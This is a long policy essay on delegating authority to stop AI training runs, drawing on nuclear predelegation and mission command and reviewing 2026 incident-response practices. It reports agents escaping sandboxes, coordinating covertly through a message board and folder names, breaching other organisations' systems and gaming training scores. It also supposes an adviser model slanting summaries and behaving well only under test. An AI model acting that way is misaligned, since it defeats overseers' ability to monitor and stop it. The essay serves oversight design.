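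Outside evaluators also face conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose tying industry funding to guaranteed access, including to unreleased models, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw the funding or the access. Government inspectors can also grow too close to a company. The LessWrong essay lists several remedies from banking, such as moving supervisors between companies at least every five years and making them wait before taking a job at a company they supervised.

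Governments also tend to cut inspections when nothing has gone wrong for a while. *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC was close to finalising plans for fewer safety and security inspections. An AI regulator's budget could also look easy to cut after a quiet year, even though the models would be much more capable than at the start of that year.

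## What do nuclear predelegation and mission command show about delegated authority?

Delegated authority is decision-making power that a senior body gives to someone closer to events, such as the senior operators who may depart from a nuclear plant's licence in an emergency. Predelegation means granting that authority before an emergency, so that nobody has to ask for it during one. It can cut the time spent escalating and deliberating over a decision to almost nothing. Armed forces have long experience with predelegation, and the riskiest example is the US decision in the 1950s to let some commanders use nuclear weapons without first consulting the president.

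### Why Eisenhower delegated nuclear authority

In 1948 the US government reserved decisions about atomic weapons for the president. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that Harry Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" choosing when to drop one. But by the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had thermonuclear weapons, and the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a president's order to its forces. A surprise attack on Washington might have killed the president and left commanders with weapons they had no authority to use.

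The law provided for successors, but few of them would have been ready to manage a nuclear war, and the same attack might have killed them too. Predelegation was also almost free, whereas a communications network that could survive any attack would have been prohibitively expensive. The political scientist Peter Feaver and the cyber specialist Kenneth Geers set out both arguments for predelegation in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*.

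President Eisenhower began predelegating nuclear authority in 1956 with air defence, allowing nuclear weapons to be used against bombers attacking US territory. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The Archive is a private research group that gets government records declassified.

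The commanders could act only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. A 1964 White House summary published by the National Security Archive shows that what they could then do depended on the attack.

| Situation | What a commander could do |
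|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threaten US territory | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, without consulting the president |
| A major attack on US forces abroad | Make "every effort" to consult, then use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |
| A nuclear attack on the United States | Make "every effort" to consult, then retaliate against the enemy responsible |

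Eisenhower revised the drafts himself to prevent a commander from using the authority by mistake. The authority ended as soon as the commander could reach the president. Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and had to certify that they had shown them to nobody else (Burr 2001). Eisenhower also insisted that they not pass the authority down without his approval.

These limits had gaps. The instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces abroad, so if Soviet tanks had overrun US forces in West Germany, the European commander could have started a nuclear war. In the Pacific, Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters lost contact with Washington for part of every day, and he reportedly gave the next level of command similar authority for when it couldn't reach him. The instructions required an attack to have happened, but General Curtis LeMay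 of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground.

### How later presidents took it back

President Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate commander who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war. They were still in force during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A few months later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

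By 1968, the orders called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing. This applied whichever country had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, describes the meeting that October at which Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, the national security adviser. Johnson approved the change the next day. The new orders let commanders limit their response and direct it at one country, and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

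Eisenhower's instructions had allowed retaliation only against the enemy responsible, and the declassified records don't fully explain how China came to be included. This may be partly because the orders depended on a separate war plan. The plan's first version, from 1960, called for a single massive attack on the whole communist bloc. A revision a few years later let the president spare individual countries, but the standing orders apparently gave commanders no instruction to do so until 1968. If so, a living president could have spared China years before a commander acting in his place could. Delegated authority can become more dangerous as circumstances change, even if no one amends it.

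The last formal predelegation seems to have ended in 1992, though much of the record is still secret. Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

By then the president had far less time to decide than in the 1950s, when military planners expected at least three or four hours, according to an account in the National Security Archive's files. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine might take half that. Officials need some of that time to identify the attack and carry out an order, which leaves the president less than ten minutes, according to estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service.

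Presidents kept more of the authority for themselves even as warning times shortened. Satellites and radar now detected launches within minutes, communications had improved, and planners had prepared options in advance. Waiting had also become less dangerous because missile submarines could survive a first attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that defenders of the current system stress that the president doesn't have to launch on a warning.

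AI companies could learn from this, because they too can reduce the harm from a slow decision. While a committee deliberates, an agent in a properly isolated sandbox can do much less damage than one that can reach the internet.

### The always/never dilemma

Feaver named the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and must never be used otherwise. Measures that help with one requirement often make the other harder. A lock that needs a code from Washington prevents unauthorised use, but it also stops a commander who has lost contact with Washington. Predelegation therefore works only if the commander already has everything needed to give a valid order, so a commander who broke the rules could give an order that looked genuine to subordinates.

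Countries have handled the dilemma differently, and have moved authority up and down the ranks as the need for a fast response changed (War on the Rocks). Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that delegating authority to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes the crisis less stable.

Feaver and Geers find a much stronger case for delegating defensive actions than offensive ones. Air defence weapons are useful for only a few minutes, and using them by mistake over North America would be less likely to start a wider war than a strike on enemy territory. The difference is even clearer for cyberattacks. A network administrator can isolate malicious software without knowing who sent it, and usually already has the authority to do so. Retaliation requires identifying the attacker, which can take months.

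An engineer who halts an AI training run is in much the same position as the administrator. She can leave the question of whether the model is misaligned or the sandbox is badly built to whoever decides whether to resume the run.

The dilemma is also milder for AI companies because stopping a model and releasing one are different acts, whereas a missile launch is a single act that must be both available and tightly controlled. A company can give many people the means to stop a run and very few the means to publish a model's weights.

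### Mission command

Predelegation works best when the people writing the rules can foresee the emergency. Mission command is a broader form of delegation for situations they can't foresee. The commander states the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates choose how to achieve that purpose.

Mission command comes from Prussia. After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, reformers wanted officers who could act without waiting for orders. Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the general staff from 1857 to 1888, developed the approach because armies that moved by railway had become too large and dispersed for one person to direct in detail. It later became known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics".

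The US Army's current mission command manual, ADP 6-0 (2019), lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a guide to the doctrine, explains that commanders delegate because none of them can keep up with all the decisions in a battle, and because subordinates often understand the situation better. A safety committee with a growing backlog has a similar problem.

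Suppose an AI company tells its engineers to stop any run in which an agent reaches the internet. That is predelegation with a clear trigger, but it doesn't cover agents that turn an internal package service into a message board. Following mission command, the company might instead tell its engineers that no agent may affect anything outside its test, and that protecting this limit is worth losing a week's work. An engineer who found the message board would then have good grounds to stop the run, even though nobody had foreseen this behaviour.

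The second order depends much more on the people who receive it. They need to be able to read the logs, trust that managers won't punish an honest mistake, and share an understanding of what the company is worried about. OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that a run could continue, even though they had already found the message board. Giving them authority to stop the run would have changed nothing unless they had also understood why the message board mattered.

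Mission command fails when these conditions are missing. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, General Karl von Steinmetz marched his army across the path of a neighbouring one, against Moltke's plan, and later ordered a costly frontal attack at Gravelotte. He took the initiative without sharing Moltke's understanding of the campaign. The king removed him from command within weeks.

General Stephen Townsend, then head of the US Army's training command, said many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice differed from doctrine. Senior leaders blamed years of mandatory training that left junior leaders few chances to lead, according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. The earlier doctrine had also used the term for several different things, which "created unforeseen ambiguity", according to the 2019 manual (Small Wars Journal's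 *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*). An AI company would create the same gap between doctrine and practice if it told engineers they could stop a run and then reprimanded the first one who did.

### A rule for delegating a stop

Suppose an alarm goes off during a training run. An engineer can stop the run at once or pass the alarm to a committee, which will reach the right answer *L* days later. The alarm is real with probability *p*. If it is real, each day of delay causes harm *H*. If it is false, stopping the run causes a loss *F*.

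On average, an immediate stop prevents *pHL* of harm and wastes (1 − *p*)*F*. The company should therefore delegate the stop when

*pHL* > (1 − *p*)*F*

In an invented example, an alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being real (*p*), a real problem does $20 million of harm a day (*H*), delegation saves ten days (*L*) and a false stop costs $5 million (*F*). The expected benefit of delegating is $10 million and the expected cost is $4.75 million, so the company gains even though 19 out of 20 alarms are false. If the other values stay the same, delegation is worthwhile whenever *p* is above *F*/(*HL* + *F*), or about 2.4 per cent.

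A short check before stopping can save more than it costs. At these values, half an hour of delay costs about $21,000 on average, while a check that rules out half of the false alarms without dismissing any real ones saves about $2.4 million. This supports OpenAI's newer practice of giving its teams 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false. But the rule assumes that harm is steady over time, and a real attack may do most of its damage in the first few hours, which would make the check more expensive.

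The cost of a false stop also depends on how long it lasts. If the $5 million is for ten idle days at $500,000 a day, a committee that cleared the run in one day would cut the cost to $500,000. The company should then accept a stop even if the chance of a real problem were only 0.25 per cent. A committee might well work faster once the run had stopped, because the managers who wanted to restart it would press for a decision, whereas they have little reason to hurry while a run continues.

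The hardest value to estimate is *p*, particularly for a danger nobody has seen before. The rule also assumes that the committee is always right. It is more useful for showing which values matter than for calculating an exact threshold.

### Why a launch is different

The same formula gives the opposite answer for a nuclear launch. *F* is now the harm from launching on a false alarm, and *HL* is the harm from waiting for the president. If a mistaken launch would be 1,000 times as bad as waiting, a commander would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the attack was real. The United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, and a missile can't be recalled after launch.

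A company can resume a paused training run, and a country that delays a nuclear launch can still launch later if enough of its weapons and communications survive. In both cases, the person with less information should have authority only to pause or wait, because someone else can reverse that decision.

Military planners used this distinction within nuclear operations. Under the instructions for Atlantic Command, the commander had to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*). The commander could therefore launch bombers while the president still had a chance to recall them.

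### How false stops erode authority

A rule that pays off on average can still look like a failure for a long time. If each alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being real, the chance that the first ten are all false is 60 per cent. In that case, the company would have spent $50 million on stops without preventing any harm. Its managers might reasonably suspect that the alarms were useless and start requiring approval for each stop, which would restore the old delay. Engineers might also hesitate to order a stop after seeing colleagues embarrassed by false alarms.

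Better evidence can make false stops rarer. US missile warning checks infrared satellite data against ground radar, because something that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. An AI company could similarly combine a monitor of the model's reasoning with a monitor of network traffic. Suppose an alarm from the first monitor has a 5 per cent chance of being real, and the second monitor detects 90 per cent of real problems and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false alarms. If the two monitors' errors are independent, an alarm that both confirm has a 49 per cent chance of being real.

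In the earlier example, requiring both monitors would raise the average net gain per initial alarm from $5.25 million to about $8.8 million. The second monitor would miss one real problem in ten, which would still go to the committee, but more slowly. However, the monitors would not be independent if an agent controlled both.

### What an AI company could delegate

The case for delegation is strongest for actions that are cheap to reverse. It weakens as mistakes become harder to undo.

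| Action | If the decision is wrong | Who could reasonably hold the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cut an agent's network access | The agent fails its task | Any on-call engineer, or software |
| Pause a training run | Computers stand idle, and the run resumes from a saved copy | Any on-call engineer |
| Withdraw an online service | Customers lose access, perhaps including security teams that depend on it | A senior manager who is always on call |
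| Resume a paused run | The original danger returns, perhaps in a model that has learned to evade controls | A safety committee |
| Release a model online | The company can withdraw the model but can't undo harm already done | Senior executives, with a veto for the board's safety committee |
| Release downloadable weights | Nobody can recall them | The board, after an outside review |

An engineer's authority should cover saving and pausing a run but not deleting the model, because deletion can't be undone and may destroy evidence that investigators need.

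Eisenhower's commanders lost their authority once they could reach the president. A company could use a similar rule, under which the safety committee takes over from the engineer when it convenes. The run should remain paused until the committee decides, since otherwise a manager could restart it by keeping the committee from meeting.

Separating the two powers also protects against misuse. An employee who dislikes a project could stop it without good reason, but the company would lose only a few days and would know who did it. If the same employee could also restart runs or publish weights, a mistake or a stolen password could do lasting damage.

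Companies will still resist, because even a reversible stop loses them part of their lead over competitors. That is a fair reason to set limits, such as requiring a second engineer to confirm any pause longer than a few hours. But the first engineer shouldn't have to wait for permission, because the first few hours of a pause reduce that lead very little.

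## What standing emergency procedures do AI developers have?

A standing emergency procedure is a written rule, in force before any emergency, that should set out when an engineer with the authority to pause a run should do so. It must specify its trigger, who may stop work without asking, whom they must tell and how soon, which records they must keep, and who can approve a restart. If it omits any of these, someone has to decide it during the emergency.

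*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a plan by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in which a company decides in advance what will trigger an emergency response and writes a playbook that gives each person a role. The plan was for models already in public use. Many of the incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, when there are no customers to report a problem and the company has to notice it itself.

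### An alert at 2 a.m.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, in the third week of a training run, a monitor raises an alarm that an agent has connected to a computer outside its sandbox. One engineer is on call. Under the first rule in the table, only an executive may stop the run. The second rule, a default stop, pauses the run unless the engineer can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

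| Time | Executive approval | Default stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The alert arrives and the engineer starts to check it | The same |
| 2:30 | She can't explain the connection, so she phones her manager | She can't explain the connection, so the run saves its state and pauses |
| 3:15 | The manager answers, but has no authority to stop the run either | The run is paused |
| 7:30 | An executive wakes up, sees the missed calls and asks for a summary | An executive wakes up and reads that the run is paused |
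| 9:30 | Executives meet to discuss a stop | Executives meet to discuss a restart |
| 10:00 | The run stops | The run restarts if the alarm was false |

The agents can keep running for eight hours under the first rule but only half an hour under the second, which stops them by default. At Hugging Face, agents gained high-level access in less than 13 hours. If the alarm is false, the default stop wastes seven and a half hours of computing, worth about $156,000 at the $500,000 a day assumed in the earlier delegation example.

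The two rules differ most when somebody doesn't answer the phone. If stopping a run requires an executive's approval, the run continues until the executive answers. With a default stop, it stays paused, so a slow reply costs money but gives the agents no extra time. This matters because all three monitoring alerts in OpenAI's account came on weekends.

A default stop doesn't help if the engineer wrongly dismisses the alarm at 2:20. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board on 27 June and still advised against stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar mistake, where human reviewers dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which kept the tasks in use for longer. A procedure therefore also needs a rule for dismissing alarms, such as requiring a second person to agree before a run continues after a serious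 alarm.

The procedure also has to specify how much to stop. Ending one agent's task disrupts very little, so software can do it at 2:00 without waiting for the engineer. But any other agents would keep running, and about 1,200 agents shared the message board in July. The engineer's half hour is better spent deciding whether to pause the whole run.

### The ten federal practices

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies drew on existing guidance for cyberattacks and on the experience of NIST's AI testing centre. The table is based on the summary in National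 Law Review.

| Practice | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Limit what agents can reach, and build a fast way to stop them |
| 2. Readiness of staff | Score incidents by severity, hold drills, and assess the risk before a run starts |
| 3. Monitoring | Define what each agent may do, and watch for departures from it |
| 4. Reliable monitors | Keep agents away from the monitors, and test the monitors by attacking them |
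| 5. Evidence | Keep the model, its surroundings and time-stamped logs |
| 6. Shutdown | Automatically stop the agents involved, and pause similar ones |
| 7. Recovery | Check that the controls work before restarting, and record the risk that remains |
| 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited |
| 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then share further details voluntarily |
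| 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate |

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists the events a shutdown policy should cover: unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or are tampered with. The monitoring condition works like the operating limits at a nuclear plant, because staff can stop a run without establishing that an agent has misbehaved.

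The third practice matters because "unintended activity" is harder to recognise in a hacking test. The responders on 27 June already knew that the agents were using the package service to get into other parts of the network. If OpenAI had written down which systems its test agents were allowed to touch, the responders would only have had to check the list to see whether this was allowed.

If an outsider hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed and don't count them as a control incident. This distinction is useful for learning how models behave on their own, but it would make a poor trigger for a shutdown because an engineer can see what an agent did long before she can tell why. The company should therefore stop the run before classifying the event.

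The fifth practice affects the order of work after a stop, because responders will want to rebuild the damaged systems quickly, which can destroy the logs they need. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts, and that any AI model used to cross-check them come from a different family than the one under investigation. They also want companies to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. This sharing may be slow, because a National Law Review article suggests running investigations under counsel's direction, where appropriate, to keep the findings legally protected.

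### Who accepts the risk of a restart

The agencies say a company should start or resume a run only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, which saves time but could leave leaders relying on an old assessment after the model has changed. Before a restart, the company should check that its monitors and shutdown tools work. It should also document its decision and test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did.

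OpenAI might have passed a replay test when it restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, because it had removed the shared password and blocked the weak points the agents had used in June. OpenAI reports that the agents then got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw and rebuilt their message board by writing messages in folder names. A replay can show that a company has fixed the weaknesses behind the last incident, but to foresee the next one, the people approving the restart would have had to know that the agents were cooperating, and why.

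When an incident happens during training, the model may have learned the bad behaviour before anyone stopped it. The agencies advise companies to restart in a way that doesn't reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it. Anthropic had done something similar in February 2026, when staff noticed signs that its Mythos Preview model was gaming its scoring during training. They threw away three days of training, went back to a saved copy from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the tasks. Three days is a modest loss, but the longer a company takes to notice the behaviour, the more training it loses.

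The agencies also recommend outside auditors, but a restart doesn't require the auditors' consent, so the decision is left to leaders who have reason to hurry. Requiring a leader to sign a written record of the accepted risk offers some protection, because it gives that leader a personal reason to ask what the repair didn't fix.

As National Law Review and The Vanguard USA describe them, the practices don't specify a role with authority to stop a run without approval, or set a time limit in minutes or hours. A company could apparently adopt all ten and still make its engineer wait for an executive whenever the automatic shutdown missed something. This gap is significant because, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. NIST plans to revise its main incident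 response guide and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, so it could still add roles and time limits.

Another complaint is that the practices serve the companies running the tests and neglect those whose systems the agents enter. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The criticism is partly unfair, since the eighth practice is about telling victims and the second includes a channel for outsiders to report problems. But a victim may well notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did, and a report sent at night is useful only if someone with authority to stop the run is monitoring the channel.

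The practices are voluntary, but the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, which could give the practices some force in lawsuits and contracts.

### What developers have put in place

Developers have published parts of an emergency procedure, much of it new. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta come from their 2025 frameworks.

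| Developer | In force, by its own account | Promised or proposed | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff pause activity after a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false | Centralised incident response; safety cases before frontier training continues | METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in internal systems, but had not verified the repairs by late October |
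| Anthropic | Software blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person | An updated version for some high-risk training environments | METR is investigating past incidents; no published test of the new software is known |
| Google DeepMind | An internal body reviews safety cases for releases and some large internal uses | No emergency stop procedure published in the framework | No published check is known |
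| Meta | Development stops at the "critical" risk level | No emergency stop procedure published in the framework | No published check is known |

The stopping rules of Google DeepMind and Meta mostly depend on how capable a model is. An agent can leave its sandbox without the model having reached a new capability level, so these rules might not apply to the alert at 2 a.m. Both companies may have internal procedures that cover it. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, but slow detection could explain the delay even if Google had a good stopping procedure.

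In its August report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It promised to centralise and strengthen its incident response, while separately reviewing how it handles alignment incidents in training and testing. Two separate procedures would be risky, because staff would first have to decide which kind of incident they had, and in early July they saw only a security problem. The newer 30-minute rule avoids this by alerting all relevant teams together.

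Anthropic has something close to a default stop for individual tasks. Its software can block an agent's command before it runs, without a person having to intervene. The company modified the software for use in reinforcement learning to avoid rewarding a model for evading it. Anthropic doesn't name the person who may pause a whole run or approve a restart. By the end of August, most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused until people could review them.

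When outside groups test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, the company also asks them to check the sandbox before every evaluation and to end any run that goes beyond its stated scope. This matters because Anthropic's July disclosures involved tests on another company's systems. Anthropic can cut off access to a model, but only if it knows something is wrong.

Anthropic had already had to stop part of its work that spring because it was producing training tasks faster than staff could review the ones its software flagged. In April it froze changes to those tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems. Each repaired task needed a new certificate before it could return to training. A freeze is a sensible way to clear a backlog, but it works only if the company can't lift it before the reviewers have finished.

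Outside scrutiny has already improved Anthropic's records. The company's first search for incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. SecurityWeek reports that this batch included a January case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a test. The later disclosures about visa forms and a false police tip point to the same weakness in detecting incidents. Even a perfect stopping rule cannot take effect until a person or an automated system raises an alarm.

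### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers have a safety case before continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. British offshore oil operators have had to write them since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people. After the first explosion, a neighbouring platform kept pumping oil while its manager tried to consult others.

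A safety case requires the developer to give a reason for continuing a run, which would otherwise continue until somebody found a reason to stop it. Most of the deliberation then happens before the run, when a delay costs money but the model isn't doing anything dangerous.

A safety case can also supply the triggers for an emergency procedure. Suppose the case for a run assumes that no agent can reach the internet. An alert that an agent has done so contradicts the argument for continuing, so the run should pause until someone has repaired the sandbox or written a better argument. An engineer on call at 2 a.m. would only have to check whether the assumption still held, not estimate the danger.

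The main weakness is that a company's executives might both commission a safety case and accept it. Google DeepMind already uses an internal body to judge safety cases for releases. For training, an outside evaluator could at least check the case's assumptions and the procedure that depends on them. An inexpensive test would be to raise an unannounced alarm at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and time how long the training run takes to stop.

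## Should deliberation be faster, or AI development slower?

A default stop can halt a training run within minutes, but people still have to decide whether to restart it, release the model or change the law. AI keeps improving while they deliberate. Decision-makers could use AI tools to decide faster, or developers could slow down until boards and governments can keep up. Both ideas have limits, and some decisions are slow for good reasons.

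### AI advisers for boards and officials

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that institutions should be better prepared because AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human decision-making would speed up much less. At ten times the pace, the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would shrink to about 31 hours. Among other remedies, they propose developing AI tools that help people reason and coordinate, and getting decision-makers to use them early. In another Forethought paper, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggest ways to develop such tools sooner, such as collecting the data they need before there is a commercial reason to.

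An AI adviser could summarise thousands of transcripts for a safety committee, estimate the chance that an alarm is real and draft the options. In the invented case of the stopped training run, the committee deliberated for 12 of the 14 days. If four of those days were spent preparing and reading papers, an adviser that did this in an hour would cut the total from 14 days to about ten. The committee would still have to wait for the second round of tests and for the absent member.

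Experiments suggest that AI tools can improve parts of this work. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) found that people with an AI assistant made forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group's. However, a second assistant, which the researchers had deliberately made overconfident, helped about as much. People may therefore benefit from an adviser even if they cannot tell a good one from a bad one.

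Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had an AI mediator write statements of a group's shared views. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and that groups were less divided afterwards. A less divided board could decide sooner, but it could also agree on the wrong answer.

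Results were worse on the task closest to a director's job. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked management consultants to advise a fictional company using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Without AI, 84 per cent got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those using GPT-4, although GPT-4 made consultants faster and better at other tasks. Today's models are much stronger and would probably avoid that mistake. But Chan and colleagues warn that people may find it harder to notice the errors AI introduces into research, and the same could happen with advice.

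### Who advises the overseers?

A director who reads a two-page summary from an AI adviser can't see what the adviser left out. If the company under review built the adviser, the company could use it to steer the board without making any false statements. The summary could describe the drawbacks of a pause in detail and the danger of continuing in one sentence, or leave a pause off the list of options. A misaligned model might slant its summaries this way without being told to, since the board decides how tightly to restrict it. It might also behave well whenever someone tested its advice.

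A regulator could use a competitor's model, but the competitor might gain from a shutdown. A downloadable model on the regulator's own computers would be harder for a company to alter, though probably less capable. Whichever it chose, the regulator could plant a serious problem in an old case file and check whether the model's summary mentioned it. This would catch careless models more reliably than deceptive ones, which might recognise the test.

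Shared advice also removes much of the benefit of having several people decide. If five directors each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If all five rely on the same misleading summary, they are no better than one director. The board could reduce this risk by having some members read the original evidence before the summary.

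Institutions can also speed up without AI advisers. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature research on AI risks could easily take decades, so companies should publish rough safety rules early and keep revising them, as they do with products. He suggests that critics focus less on the rigor of the first version and more on how often companies revise it and whether they resolve the open questions. Frequent revision can also weaken rules, as when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so someone outside the company has to compare the versions.

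### Proposals to slow development

Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn much from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. It would also give the public more time to deliberate. The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from an open letter of that name, published at the end of July 2026, which Amodei links to in his essay.

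His plan starts with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this, because competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

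Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added proposals for legislation on 30 November. One would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study the new model.

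A simple model shows how much such a wait might slow progress. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the rate of progress is proportional to the capability of the model doing it. Without a wait, capability grows at a rate *k*. With a wait of *W* days, the model doing the research is always *W* days out of date, and the new growth rate *r* satisfies

*r* = *k*e^(−*rW*)

The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate.

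| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 129 days | 157 days | 172 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 72 days |
| 10 days | 17 days | 34 days | 43 days |

The wait slows progress most when progress is fastest. If capability doubled every ten days, it would grow 512-fold between two quarterly board meetings, but about fourfold with a 90-day wait. If people still did all the research, the wait would not slow progress at all. A company might avoid the rule by making many improvements, each too small to start a new waiting period.

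OpenAI proposed a different mechanism on the same day. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. The idea builds on a November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

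OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Perplexity is fairly easy to calculate, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so OpenAI would also use other tests.

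A threshold suits slow institutions better than a fixed wait, because the developer can't proceed until the reviewers have finished. However, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. An agreement would also have to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that in September OpenAI had called for international standards that would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release. Unless governments enforce the thresholds, a company that falls behind could leave the agreement.

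Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### The objections to slowing down

The White House opposes a broad slowdown. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's September essay. According to MeriTalk, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but a bill to slow development would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

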